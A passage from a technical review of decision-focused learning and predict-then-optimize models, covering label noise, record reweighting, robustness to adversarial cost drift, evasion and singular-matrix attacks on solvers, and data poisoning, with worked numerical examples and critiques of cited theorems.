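| Shortest path, 100 | Full | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Shortest path, 1,000 | None | 13.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Shortest path, 1,000 | Full | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| Round trip, 100 | None | 22.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
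| Round trip, 100 | Full | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |
| Round trip, 1,000 | None | 21.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Round trip, 1,000 | Full | 41.4 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 22.2 |

With 100 records, the three losses were significantly better than empirical regret in 24 of 36 comparisons on these two problems and never significantly worse. With 1,000 records, they were better in 13 comparisons and worse in four, three of which were on shortest paths without noise. The k-NN loss helped most overall. Some of the gains came with few records and no noise, so the losses also help when data is scarce.

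The RO loss never made a significant difference on round trips because its worst case made every trip 50 percent longer, which left the best trip unchanged. Each of the 190 links between towns could take up to 50 percent longer, and these increases could total at most 23.75, counting 50 percent as 0.5. A round trip uses only 20 links, so slowing all of them by 50 percent totals 10, which is within the limit.

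The RO loss did help on the grid, even though a path there has only 18 roads, which also fit within the limit. Perhaps the solver could split a trip between several routes and so use more roads than the limit covers.

The third problem was to schedule tasks on machines, using real energy prices from 2011 to 2013. Only two differences were significant, both in favor of the new losses. With 500 days of training data, each setting had only one run, and some of the new losses did worse than empirical regret.

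### Did noise cost the decision-focused models more?

Schutte and colleagues compare their losses with empirical regret, but their figures also let us compare how noise affects decision-focused and two-stage models. Regret is a poor guide here because the test costs are noisy too. Even a perfect forecast of the mean costs would have high regret at full noise, since it couldn't predict which route would be fastest on a given day.

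The total cost of a model's decisions is a better measure. It equals the best possible total multiplied by one plus the regret. The best possible total is the same for every model on the same data, so dividing one model's total by another's cancels it. The next table shows how much less, in percent, each decision-focused model's decisions cost than the squared-error model's, calculated from the averages above.

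| Problem and number of records | SPO+, no noise | SPO+, full noise | SPO+ with k-NN, full noise | PFYL, no noise | PFYL, full noise | PFYL with k-NN, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 100 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 | −0.2 | 6.5 |
| Shortest path, 1,000 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Round trip, 100 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| Round trip, 1,000 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 13.6 |

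Noise hurt the decision-focused models more than the squared-error model, reducing their advantage in every row. SPO+ lost between about a fifth and a half of its lead, and PFYL lost all of its lead on shortest paths with 100 records. But SPO+ still made better decisions than the squared-error model on both problems, so these results give no reason to prefer squared error when records are noisy. The k-NN loss restored much of the lost advantage.

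Results varied considerably between datasets, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. PFYL may also have performed worse because it used only one random draw per training step. On the scheduling problem with 100 days of data, SPO+'s lead grew slightly with noise, from 2.1 to 3.0 percent.

Scarce data also hurt the decision-focused models more. Without noise, cutting the records from 1,000 to 100 raised regret with squared error by 3.0 percentage points on shortest paths and 1.5 on round trips. Regret rose by 5.5 points on both with SPO+, and by slightly more than 5 with PFYL.

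Evidence from industry is weaker. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation*, argue that a decision loss makes a model more likely to overfit noisy data. On Meituan, a Chinese services platform, they tested a method that sets discounts for groups of similar cases. According to their table, it brought in 0.13 percent more orders than a two-stage system over two weeks, and 0.53 percent more than a decision-focused system over the next two. The second gap could be larger because the comparisons ran in different weeks, and the paper's text gives much larger gains than its table.

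### Finding the records that harm decisions

A company can also give unreliable records less weight. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) do this in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*. Their method estimates how each noisy record affects decisions on a small set of clean records.

It relies on reduced costs, a standard tool of linear programming. Each edge leaving a corner of the feasible region has a direction δ. The edge's reduced cost is ĉ·δ, the increase in predicted cost per unit moved along it. If no reduced cost is negative, the corner is optimal. Dividing a reduced cost by the length of δ gives the distance the predicted cost vector can move before that edge leads to a decision with lower predicted cost.

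In the earlier two-route example, Model A predicts 34 and 33 minutes, so the solver picks the second route. The edge toward the first route has δ = (1, −1) and a reduced cost of 1 minute. An error of 0.7 minutes in the right direction would make the two predicted times equal.

The method then uses an influence function, which estimates how the fitted model would change if one training record counted slightly more. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the effect of record j on a reduced cost for clean day v is

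RCIF = −(δ·rⱼ) · κ(xᵥ, xⱼ),

where rⱼ is the model's prediction for record j minus the recorded costs, and κ measures how closely the features of the two days match. A record has a large effect if its features resemble those of the clean day and its error lies in a direction that matters for the decision.

For each clean day, the method usually uses the edge with the smallest margin. If the decision is right, it gives more weight to records that increase the margin. If the decision is wrong, it gives more weight to records that reduce the margin, and the best-performing version uses only edges that would truly lower the cost. The score Ψⱼ of a record is its average effect on the margin over all clean days, with the sign reversed on days when the decision is wrong. The record's new weight is proportional to exp(0.05·Ψⱼ). The method then refits the model, and runs the whole process five times.

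Suppose the true times on a clean day are 30 and 35 minutes, so Model A's choice of the second route is wrong. A noisy record with similar features (κ = 1) has times of 40 and 31, and Model A again predicts 34 and 33. The error is (−6, +2), so the RCIF is 8. Giving this record more weight would make the model favor the wrong route more strongly, so its score is −8. A record with times of 29 and 36 scores +8. If this is the only clean day, the second record gets 2.2 times the weight of the first.

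### What reweighting achieved

On a four-by-four grid, Zhang and colleagues added large random errors to 20 percent of 400 training records and kept 100 other records clean. Ordinary least squares had a mean regret of 1.003, compared with 0.851 when all the records were clean. Reweighting lowered the regret to 0.944, which removed 39 percent of the increase caused by the errors. A similar method that scores records by their effect on the SPO+ loss lowered it to 0.956. When the true costs were degree-four polynomials of the features, reweighting removed about half of the increase.

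Reweighting helped less on randomly generated linear programs, where regret fell from 0.356 to 0.345. With a small neural network as the predictor, repeated reweighting gave slightly higher regret than no reweighting, although a single round of a simpler version helped.

The number of clean records also matters. In another test on the four-by-four grid, reweighting with five clean records raised regret from 0.986 to 1.060. Reweighting with 20 made almost no difference, and with 100 it lowered regret from 0.952 to 0.909. When half of the noisy records were bad, training on 100 clean records alone did better than reweighting.

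Zhang and colleagues also prove that reweighting lowers an upper bound on regret if there are enough clean records. But the proof requires the errors added to bad records to be more than 24 times the model's largest remaining error on any record, including the bad ones. A linear model can hardly meet this condition when the bad records are scattered at random, so the experiments are better evidence for reweighting than the theorem is.

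Simpler methods did better against large random errors. Trimmed least squares repeatedly drops the records with the largest prediction errors and refits the model. In another test, with 20 percent bad records, it lowered regret from 0.960 to 0.854, compared with 0.909 for reweighting. Zhang and colleagues supplied it with the true share of bad records, which gave it an advantage. Huber regression, which limits the effect of large errors without needing that share, lowered regret only to 0.927 in that test but did much better than reweighting on the random linear programs.

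The ranking of trimming and reweighting changed when the label errors were smaller but pushed labels toward the nearest point where the best decision changes. Zhang and colleagues altered 40 percent of the records this way, each by enough to change its best path. Trimming raised regret from 0.859 to 0.898 because the bad records no longer stood out, while reweighting lowered it slightly, to 0.851.

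In a different test, they altered 30 percent of the records, within a small limit, just enough to change the best decision. No method improved on ordinary least squares. They attribute this to the weak signal from such small errors. But ordinary least squares already did about as well as a model trained on clean records, so the other methods had almost no damage to correct.

These experiments don't compare how noise affects decision-focused and two-stage training, because the reweighted models all use squared error and the only SPO+ models were trained on the clean records. The experiments do show that least squares can tolerate many records with the wrong best decision. When 40 percent of the records had this error, its regret was only 4 percent higher than with clean data. Zhang and colleagues didn't test PFYL, which learns from the best decision in each record and so would have had the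 wrong target for those 40 percent.

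## What if the true costs move against the decision?

The true costs can change after the model has made its decision, and a cautious planner may want to know how much harm the worst change could do. Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues treat this as a game in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks* (GameSec 2023). The learner commits to a prediction, and the solver turns it into a decision. An adversary who knows the true costs then sees the decision and shifts the costs, within a limit, to make it as bad as possible.

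The adversary can stand for bad luck, such as a new variant of a virus that changes how many patients need a hospital bed. In their survey, Mandi and colleagues describe the study as one of label noise, but the noise is in the test labels, so cleaner training records wouldn't protect against it.

### Ordering for the worst case

Suppose a hospital expects to need 100 beds, and demand may then move by up to r = 10 in either direction. Each missing bed costs 9 and each surplus bed costs 1. If the hospital orders q beds, with q between 90 and 110, its worst-case loss is the larger of

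9 · (110 − q) and q − 90.

Ordering 100 beds risks a loss of 90, because the adversary can raise demand to 110. Ordering 108 limits the loss to 18, whether demand rises to 110 or falls to 90. The eight extra beds cost 8 if demand stays at 100, but they reduce the worst-case loss by 72.

If a missing bed and a surplus bed both cost 1, the best order is still 100. The most it can lose is 10, and ordering more or fewer beds would let the adversary cause a larger loss.

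### Two ways to train for drift

Write f(z, y) for the payoff of decision z when the true label is y, z*(ŷ) for the decision that follows from prediction ŷ, and y₀ for the true label before the drift. The adversary picks the shift ε*, of length at most r, that makes f(z*(ŷ), y₀ + ε) as low as possible. Johnson-Yu and colleagues compare two training methods that anticipate this shift:

Robust TS (robust two-stage): minimize the average of ‖ŷ − (y₀ + ε*)‖².

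Robust DFL (robust decision-focused learning): maximize the average of f(z*(ŷ), y₀ + ε*).

Both are Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. An earlier two-page abstract, *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), describes only the decision-focused game as zero-sum. The learner and the adversary in that game care about the same payoff, so whatever one gains the other loses. In Robust TS, the learner wants to predict the shifted label accurately, while the adversary wants a bad decision.

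Both players in Robust TS can therefore do worse at the same time. If the hospital predicts 100, demand rises to 110, giving a prediction error of 10 and a loss of 90. If it predicts 112, demand falls to 90, giving an error of 22 and a loss of 22. The second outcome is worse for both the learner, whose objective is a small error, and the adversary, whose objective is a large loss.

This difference affects training. In a zero-sum game, an algorithm can usually hold the worst shift fixed while it updates the model, as with the worst-case losses described earlier. In Robust TS, this omits part of the gradient, because changing the prediction also changes the shift, and the adversary didn't choose that shift to maximize the prediction error.

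### When does anticipating drift help?

Johnson-Yu and colleagues call an objective r-defendable at y₀ if some other prediction has a better worst-case payoff than y₀. The hospital's objective is defendable when shortages cost more than surpluses, because predicting 108 is then safer than predicting 100, but not when the two cost the same.

By their Theorem 1, anticipating drift can help only if the objective is asymmetric. Let z₀ be the best decision for y₀. If the objective is defendable, the worst shifts for z₀ are not exactly the shifts of length r. With equal bed costs, the two full-size shifts (to 90 and to 110) are equally bad for an order of 100, so the objective is symmetric. With unequal costs, the shift to 110 is the worst.

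The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. Let ẑ be a decision with a better worst case than z₀, let ε̂ be the worst shift for ẑ, and let ε₀ be a worst shift for z₀. Then

f(ẑ, y₀) ≥ f(ẑ, y₀ + ε̂) > f(z₀, y₀ + ε₀) = f(z₀, y₀ + ε̂) ≥ f(z₀, y₀).

The first step holds because the adversary could have left the label unchanged. The second is the definition of defendability. The third assumes that all full-size shifts are equally bad for z₀ and takes ε̂ to be one of them. Together, the steps imply that ẑ is better than z₀ at the original label, which is impossible because z₀ is the best decision there.

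The last step of the proof assumes that the payoff is quasiconvex in the label, meaning that its value at any point between two labels is at most the larger of its values at those labels. Since y₀ lies halfway between y₀ + ε̂ and y₀ − ε̂, where the payoffs are equal, the payoff at y₀ can't be higher than at either.

But in that case the drift does no harm. In the hospital with equal costs, an order of 100 has a payoff of 0 at a demand of 100 and −10 at 90 or 110, so the payoff is higher in the middle than at either end. The quadratic objective that Johnson-Yu and colleagues use to illustrate symmetry, 1 − (ŷ − y)², violates the condition in the same way.

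The condition also makes the theorem useless for determining when anticipating drift helps, though the theorem remains true. If every full-size shift is equally bad and the payoff at y₀ is no higher, then a shift of zero is just as bad as a full-size one. The full-size shifts can therefore never be the only worst ones, whether or not the objective is defendable.

The paper's definition reverses the condition, requiring the payoff to be quasiconvex in the prediction and quasiconcave in the label (the payoff between two labels is never below the smaller of the payoffs at those labels). This may be a slip, because the minimax theorem the paper also relies on needs the version used in the proof. The quadratic example doesn't fully satisfy either version because it is concave in both the prediction and the label.

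Without the proof's condition, its conclusion can fail when one option is safe. Suppose a clinic can open a ward of exactly 100 beds, which earns 100 minus 10 for every bed by which demand differs from 100, or hire a contractor, which earns 50 whatever the demand. At a demand of 100, the ward is better. If demand can shift by up to 10, the ward's only worst cases are 90 and 110, where it earns nothing and the contractor still earns 50. A prediction of 120 would make the solver choose the contractor, so anticipating drift helps even though the ward's payoff is symmetric.

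A small change makes the example fit the paper's printed definition too. If the contractor earns 100, the two options tie at a demand of exactly 100. Suppose the solver chooses the ward there and the contractor everywhere else. For any true demand, all predictions other than 100 then give the same payoff, and a prediction of 100 gives that payoff or less, so the payoff is quasiconvex in the prediction. Both options' payoffs are quasiconcave in the label. The theorem's conclusion still fails, so the theorem is false under one reading of the condition and vacuous under the other.

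The intuition does hold when the solver can choose any point and the loss depends only on the distance between the decision and the true label. The adversary can then always move the label directly away from the decision. A decision at distance d from y₀ ends up at distance d + r from the label, so d = 0 is best. These conditions cover the quadratic example and the hospital with equal costs, but not the clinic, which has only two options.

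Asymmetry doesn't guarantee a benefit either. If a company chooses between two single-road routes that take 30 and 35 minutes, the worst shift adds r minutes to the road the company picks. The objective is asymmetric in the theorem's sense because there is only one worst shift. But the worst-case times are 30 + r and 35 + r, so the first route is still the better choice.

### How far apart can the two robust methods be?

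Theorem 2 compares the methods when the model is flexible enough to make the best prediction for every case separately. It measures the payoff of the best decision before the drift minus the worst-case payoff of the chosen decision after it. Unlike decision regret, this measure doesn't compare the decision with the best one available after the drift. If the payoff changes by at most L for each unit of change in the label, then

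0 ≤ loss of Robust DFL ≤ loss of Robust TS ≤ 2L · ‖y_RT − y₀‖ + L · r,

where y_RT is the prediction that Robust TS makes. The middle inequality follows from the definitions, because Robust DFL directly looks for the best worst-case payoff.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap between the methods is at most L · r. This follows if Robust TS always predicts y₀, and they argue that it does because any other prediction would provoke a stronger attack and a larger error. The hospital example contradicts that argument. When the hospital predicts 100, demand moves to 110 and the error is 10. If it predicts 108, or just below, demand still moves to 110 but the error is only about 2. Robust TS therefore also moves to 108, and the gap between the methods is zero.

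The same happens whenever the decision is a single quantity and the loss grows steadily with any shortage or surplus. Both methods then give the quantity at which the worst shortage and the worst surplus are equally bad. The paper's example of a strict gap is of this kind, so it doesn't show that one exists.

A weaker bound still holds. Predicting y₀ gives an error of at most r, so the best Robust TS prediction must lie within r of a shifted label. That label lies within r of y₀, so the prediction is at most 2r from y₀, and the gap is at most 5L · r. In the hospital example this limit is 450, which is too loose to give a good estimate of the actual gap.

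A strict gap can occur when the label has several parts. Suppose one route is a single road that takes 33 minutes, and another consists of four roads that take 7.5 minutes each, or 30 in total. The shift can have length up to 5, which is enough to add 5 minutes to one road or 2.5 minutes to each of four. In the worst case, the single road takes 38 minutes and the four roads take 40, so Robust DFL chooses the single road.

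Robust TS chooses the four roads because that choice requires a smaller prediction error, even though its worst case is 2 minutes longer. The prediction must be close to the shifted times but still lead the solver to the route that caused the shift. If the truck uses the four roads, they take 40 minutes after the shift and the single road takes 33, so the prediction has to be wrong about the difference by at least 7 minutes. If the truck uses the single road, that road takes 38 minutes and the four roads take 30, so the prediction has to be wrong by at least 8.

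### Hospital beds, stocks and advertisements

Johnson-Yu and colleagues tested standard and robust versions of both methods on four problems, each with 30 random seeds. The models were not flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. The main tests used the same radius r as the robust models' training.

| Problem | Classification in the paper | Result under adversarial drift |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods. Robust DFL beat standard DFL at r = 3, 4 and 5 (p < 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00001) |
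| Picking the most useful resource | Asymmetric | Both decision-focused methods beat both two-stage methods. Robust DFL varied less between runs than standard DFL at r = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 (p < 0.00001 each) |
| Stock portfolio | Symmetric | The robust methods beat the standard ones, and Robust DFL did especially well |
| Choosing websites for advertisements | Symmetric | All four methods did about equally well, with standard DFL slightly ahead of standard TS |

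The decision-focused models had larger prediction errors than the two-stage models on all four problems. On the first two, even standard DFL led to much better decisions than Robust TS, so the training objective mattered more there than preparing for drift.

Preparing for a shift can help the hospital because missing beds reduce its payoff much more than surplus beds do. The payoff is about 0.93 when the order matches demand, 0.90 with three surplus beds and 0.33 with three missing beds. If demand can move by 3, the payoff from an order that matches the original demand can fall to 0.33. Ordering 1.5 extra beds raises the worst case to about 0.87.

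Standard DFL can learn to order extra beds even when its training data has no drift, because an inflexible model can't predict every day's demand. Suppose daily demand is spread evenly between 80 and 120, and the features give no information about it. The next table shows the average loss at the earlier costs of 9 and 1, both without drift and when the adversary can move each day's demand by 10.

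| Training | Order | Loss without drift | Loss with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TS | 100 | 50 | 108 |
| Robust TS, holding each shift fixed | 103 | 40 | 93 |
| Standard DFL | 116 | 18 | 44 |
| Robust DFL | 124 | 24 | 36 |

Standard DFL orders enough beds for 90 percent of days because shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses, and these extra beds also help when demand drifts. Robust TS barely changes its order because the adversary raises demand on some days and lowers it on others, so the shifts partly cancel in the average. With the full gradient, its order would stay at 100. In the experiment, too, both decision-focused models learned to overestimate demand.

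The resource problem is weaker evidence of robustness because the decision-focused model has a large advantage before any drift occurs. Each resource has a feature x and a true usefulness of 10x³ − 6.5x, but the models can only fit a line. If x varies evenly between −1 and 1, a model trained with least squares learns a slope of −0.5 and picks the resource with the lowest x, which is worth about −3.5 if x is near −1. A decision-focused model can learn an upward slope and pick the resource with the highest x, which is worth about 3.5 if x is near 1.

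Drift doesn't change this advantage. The adversary lowers the usefulness of the chosen resource by r, whichever one the model picks. Every model loses the same amount, so anticipating the shift can't improve the choice. The lower variance of Robust DFL must come from something else in training, perhaps the smoothing needed to differentiate through the choice.

The portfolio objective isn't symmetric in the sense of Theorem 1, because the worst shift always lowers the returns of the stocks in the portfolio. For a portfolio with weights z, this shift lowers the portfolio's return by r · ‖z‖, which is smaller when the money is spread over more stocks. Johnson-Yu and colleagues consider the objective symmetric, so they didn't expect robust training to help.

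With expected returns of 0.2 and 0.1 and the paper's risk penalty of 0.1 · ‖z‖², the best portfolio puts 75 percent in the first stock. If the returns can shift by 0.2, the best worst-case portfolio puts only about 60 percent there. The game therefore predicts the benefit reported in the paper, even for a perfect model. The advertising objective isn't symmetric either, because the worst shift always lowers the click rates of the chosen websites. So none of the four problems tests symmetric worst-case shifts.

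A company must also guess the radius. When the training and test radii differed, Robust DFL beat Robust TS in most combinations, but it could do worse when it was trained for more drift than occurred. In the first hospital example, 108 is the ideal order if demand can move by 10. If demand can move by only 5, that order's worst-case loss is 13, compared with 9 for the ideal order of 104 and 45 for an order of 100. If demand can move by 20, its worst-case loss is 108, compared with 36 for the ideal order of 116. With these costs, overestimating the drift adds much less to the worst-case loss than underestimating it.

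### Later tests

The 2023 experiments trained the decision-focused models by differentiating through the solver, so they don't show how SPO+ responds to an adversary. Many later robust methods address other changes. Wen and colleagues protect against whole distributions, *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses regularization to guard against worst-case covariate shift, and the worst-case regret losses of 2026 compare each decision with the best one after the change.

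*Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) tests this more directly. A smuggler predicts the cost of each road and looks for the cheapest route, while the government can add delays to a few roads. The government knows both the true costs and the smuggler's predictions. It moves first, and the smuggler, who is the learner, sees the delays before choosing a route, so the only unknowns are the original costs.

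Ordinary decision-focused training can still fail. Suppose two routes cost 10 + x and 10 − x, and a model predicts 10 + 0.6x and 10 − 0.6x. The model always ranks the routes correctly, so its regret is zero. At x = 2 the true costs are 12 and 8. The government then adds a delay of 3 to the second route, which raises its cost to 11, still less than 12. But with the delay included, the model predicts 11.2 for the first route and 11.8 for the second, so the smuggler takes the first, whose true cost is 12.

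Hartmann and Naghizadeh propose training on costs that already include delays. One version picks the delayed roads at random. The other uses the delays that would most harm a smuggler who knew the true costs. In both versions, the delays don't depend on the model's predictions, so they can stay fixed during training, whereas Robust DFL has to find new shifts as its decisions change.

They trained the decision-focused models with SPO+ and let the government delay up to five roads. On a five-by-five grid with degree-eight costs, standard decision-focused training had lower regret than squared error when no roads were delayed, but about 13 percentage points higher regret when roads were delayed. Training on random delays reduced regret to about 3 points below that of squared error, and training on the most harmful delays reduced it to about 6 points below. With degree-three costs, all the methods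 had similar average regret, but standard decision-focused training varied more between runs.

Results on the road network of Anaheim, California, which has 914 links, were mixed. With degree-ten costs, squared error beat every decision-focused method, including both versions trained for delays, once the government added delays. With degree-twelve costs, every decision-focused method beat squared error, by about 100 points for standard training and 150 for training on the most harmful delays. The costs were simulated, and each setting had only five runs. Training for delays helped in most cases, but whether decision-focused training beat squared error depended on how badly the model fitted the costs.

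## How do attacks on inputs and training data affect these models?

An attacker can cause a bad decision without changing the true costs, by altering either a trained model's inputs (evasion) or its training data (poisoning).

### A small step in the worst direction

The fast gradient sign method is a standard evasion attack. It moves every feature by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises a chosen loss J:

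x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The choice of J matters. Suppose a model predicts each route's time in minutes as 10 plus 20 times a traffic reading. For two routes with readings of 1.00 and 1.25, it predicts 30 and 35 minutes, and the true times are 32 and 34. With ε = 0.15, the attacker can move each prediction by up to 3 minutes.

An attack on prediction error lowers the first prediction and raises the second, to 27 and 38. The summed squared error rises from 5 to 41, but the truck still takes the faster route. An attack on regret raises the first prediction and lowers the second, to 33 and 32. The summed squared error is still 5, but the truck takes the second route and loses 2 minutes.

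Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, ran both attacks on ten decision-focused methods, with ε set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. A two-stage model served as the baseline. There were three problems, each in two versions:

- In the knapsack problem, the items are the 48 half-hours of a day on the Irish electricity market. A linear model predicts each item's value from eight features, such as the weather.
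- The portfolio problem uses simulated returns and a linear model.
- In the Warcraft problem, a neural network looks at a picture of a video-game map and predicts the cost of crossing each tile, and the solver finds the cheapest path.

The table lists the methods whose decisions Farhat found most robust overall, meaning that their regret changed least.

| Problem | Most robust decisions |
|---|---|
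| Knapsack, capacity 60 | DBB, IMLE |
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | QPTL, two-stage, DBB, IMLE |
| Portfolio, degree-one returns | DBB, IMLE, PFYL |
| Portfolio, degree-16 returns | PFYL, Listwise |
| Warcraft, both map sizes | SPO+, DBB, IMLE |

IMLE works like DBB but also adds random noise. QPTL smooths the problem with a quadratic term, and Listwise trains the model to rank known decisions by objective value.

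On the knapsack problem, models with lower regret before the attacks were more robust to the attack on prediction error but less robust to the attack on regret. On the other two problems, all the models held up fairly well against both attacks.

Farhat suggests that a model with low regret has learned which predictions lead to good decisions, so it can tolerate errors that aren't aimed at the decision. But it is more vulnerable than a model with high regret to attacks designed to increase regret, because it identifies the best decision more accurately and so gives those attacks a clearer target.

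### Weak attacks can look like robust models

A simpler explanation for the reversal may be that the attacks differed in strength. Regret has no useful gradient, so Farhat computed each attack on regret with the surrogate used to train that model. A method with a more informative gradient tends to produce a model with lower regret, but the same gradient also gives the attacker better directions. Worse models therefore tend to look more robust because the attacks on them are weaker.

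In the example above, an attack that uses SPO+ would fail. The predicted gap of 5 minutes is more than half the true gap of 2, so the SPO+ loss and its gradient are both zero, and the attack leaves the readings unchanged. But any change larger than 0.125 in the right direction would flip the decision.

DBB has the same weakness whenever the model's decision is already the best one. It adds a multiple of the true costs to the predicted costs and checks whether the decision changes. A route that is the fastest under both sets of costs is also the fastest under their sum, so the gradient is zero. DBB and IMLE were among the most robust methods in five of the six settings, and some of that robustness may reflect weak attacks. This weakness can't explain their results under the attack on prediction error, which doesn't use their surrogates.

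The two-stage model was not tested against an attack on regret because, as Farhat explains, it has no surrogate loss of its own. But SPO+ needs only predictions, true costs and a solver, so it could have supplied a gradient for the two-stage model. A fairer test would attack every model with the same methods, including a direct search that tries many small changes and keeps the one with the highest regret. Without such a test, the two-stage model's place in the table doesn't show that it is more robust than the decision-focused models.

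### Are inaccurate models easier to attack?

Farhat's main hypothesis is that models are vulnerable when they make good decisions from inaccurate predictions. The evidence is a correlation across three problems. Prediction errors were large on the knapsack problem, where the attacks did the most harm, and small on the other two.

However, these errors are in different units. A typical return in the simulated portfolio data is about 0.1, while the knapsack values contain noise with a standard deviation of about 5. A model could therefore predict returns badly and still have a smaller error than a good knapsack model. The problems also differ in their constraints, features and predictors, any of which could affect robustness.

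Comparing methods within one problem avoids these differences, but Farhat points to only one such comparison. On the Warcraft problem, a method called MAP had the largest prediction error, and the attacks harmed its decisions most.

The hypothesis does make sense in theory. Suppose two routes take 30 and 50 minutes. A model that predicts 30 and 31 has no regret, but an attack that moves each prediction by slightly more than half a minute costs the truck 20 minutes. An accurate model would need a change of more than 10 minutes in each prediction. More generally, if an attack moves the predicted cost vector by at most δ, the earlier accuracy bound gives

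regret after the attack ≤ (‖ĉ − c‖ + δ) · diam(S).

If a small change in an accurate model's predictions is enough to flip its decision, the two options must have nearly equal true costs, so choosing the worse one does little harm. An attack can therefore cause such a model a large loss only by changing its predictions a lot.

But not every inaccurate model is vulnerable. If a model's predictions are all a tenth of the accurate ones, its errors are large, but the same change in the inputs also moves its predictions only a tenth as far. Its decisions therefore flip at the same ε as the accurate model's. Vulnerability depends on how large the predicted gap is compared with how far the attack can move it, and on whether the true gap is large when the predicted gap is small. Measuring these would test the hypothesis better than measuring prediction error.

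Training on worst-case inputs, as in E2E-AT, is one defence against evasion.

### Inputs that leave the solver without an answer

If the model predicts the constraints, an attacker may be able to stop the solver from returning any decision. Suppose a company must send out exactly 100 trucks to carry exactly 120 tonnes. Each truck carries 1 tonne on the first route and a tonnes on the second, and the model predicts a. If a = 1.5, the company should send 40 trucks down the second route. If a = 1.01, the equations give 2,000 trucks on the second route and −1,900 on the first, and if a = 1, they have no solution.

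At a = 1 the matrix of coefficients is singular, and software that tries to invert it may return NaN ("not a number"). The condition number measures how close a matrix is to being singular. It is the most the matrix stretches any vector divided by the least, which is about 10 for a = 1.5 and 400 for a = 1.01.

In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) searched for inputs that make a neural network output a singular matrix. Their first attack aims for a matrix with a row or column of zeros, the second aims for the nearest singular matrix, and the third raises the condition number. The table shows how often each attack produced NaN, in percent.

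| Task | Zero row or column | Nearest singular matrix | Higher condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, 40 constraints | 100 | 0.7 | 85 |
| Assignment, 50 constraints | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.7 | 53 |
| Speed planning for a car | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The crudest attack worked best, although aiming for the nearest singular matrix should be easier in theory, because rounding errors leave that nearest matrix slightly invertible. In the Sudoku task, the network read the puzzle and its rules from a picture. In the driving task, the attacker could change only the picture of a traffic sign, not the car's speed or its distance from the car ahead. Programming the car to respond to NaN with a fixed emergency action wouldn't solve the problem, because the safest action depends on the traffic.

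Their defence limits the condition number to a chosen value B. Before the solver runs, an extra layer finds the directions that the matrix stretches by less than 1/B of the maximum and increases their stretch to that level. No attack succeeded against the defence at any of the four values of B tested, which ranged from 2 to 200.

The defence usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. In the Sudoku task, average accuracy rose from 91 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. In the assignment task with 50 constraints, the loss rose from 4.4 to 11.5 with B = 10 but fell to 3.9 with B = 200. In the speed planning task, the defended models had a much lower average loss, but the undefended model's loss varied greatly between runs.

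An answer can be defined and still be bad. In the truck example with a = 1.01, a limit of B = 100 changes the answer to about 540 trucks on one route and −430 on the other. The result proved by Wong and colleagues allows for such answers because it bounds the relative error by the original condition number divided by B, and this ratio is large for a nearly singular matrix. They suggest passing this estimate to later software, which can use it to determine whether the answer is reliable.

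A solver can also fail without producing NaN. When no decision satisfied the inequality constraints, the solver qpth returned a wrong answer without a warning, while another solver reported that the problem was infeasible. These tests used 2021 software, but checking every decision against the constraints is a sensible precaution with any version.

This weakness comes from predicting the constraints, however the model was trained. A two-stage model that predicts the same matrix could also fail, although Wong and colleagues didn't test one. Most models in this field predict only costs and keep the constraint matrix fixed, so this attack can't change it.

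### Poisoned training records

Poisoning is a known danger for models trained for accuracy. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression on health-care, loan and house-price data, and proposed a defence with a proven upper limit on the harm from poisoning.

An attacker can cause bad decisions by changing only the inputs in the training data. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes multiplied by a traffic reading, and another always takes 28 minutes. The attacker raises every traffic reading in the training records by 10 percent but leaves the recorded travel times unchanged. A 30-minute trip now appears next to a reading of 1.1 instead of 1, so the model learns to multiply the reading by 27.3 instead of 30. On a day with a true reading of 1, it predicts 27.3 minutes for the first road and picks it. The trip takes 30 minutes, for a regret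 of 2 minutes.

Decision-focused training would learn the same multiplier, 27.3, if it used the same formula. In the altered records, the two roads tie at a reading of about 1.027, and only that multiplier makes the model switch roads at that reading. Poisoned data that distorts the relation between features and costs can therefore harm both kinds of model.

Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, studied attackers who aim directly at the decision. The attacker adds a small shift sᵢ to the features of each record, within fixed limits. There are two levels to the problem:

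attacker: choose the shifts s to maximize the harm from the decision on a target day, using the trained model θ*(s);

learner: θ*(s) = the parameters that minimize the training loss on the records (xᵢ + sᵢ, cᵢ).

The solver adds a further optimization problem, because it turns the trained model's prediction into a decision.

To find a better set of shifts, the attacker must know how each one would change the trained model. Kinsey describes the method in her thesis, *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (2024). The attacker replays the training and tracks the effect of the shifts through each step. If δ is the step size and L the training loss, then

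dθₜ/ds = dθₜ₋₁/ds − δ · d(∇L)/ds.

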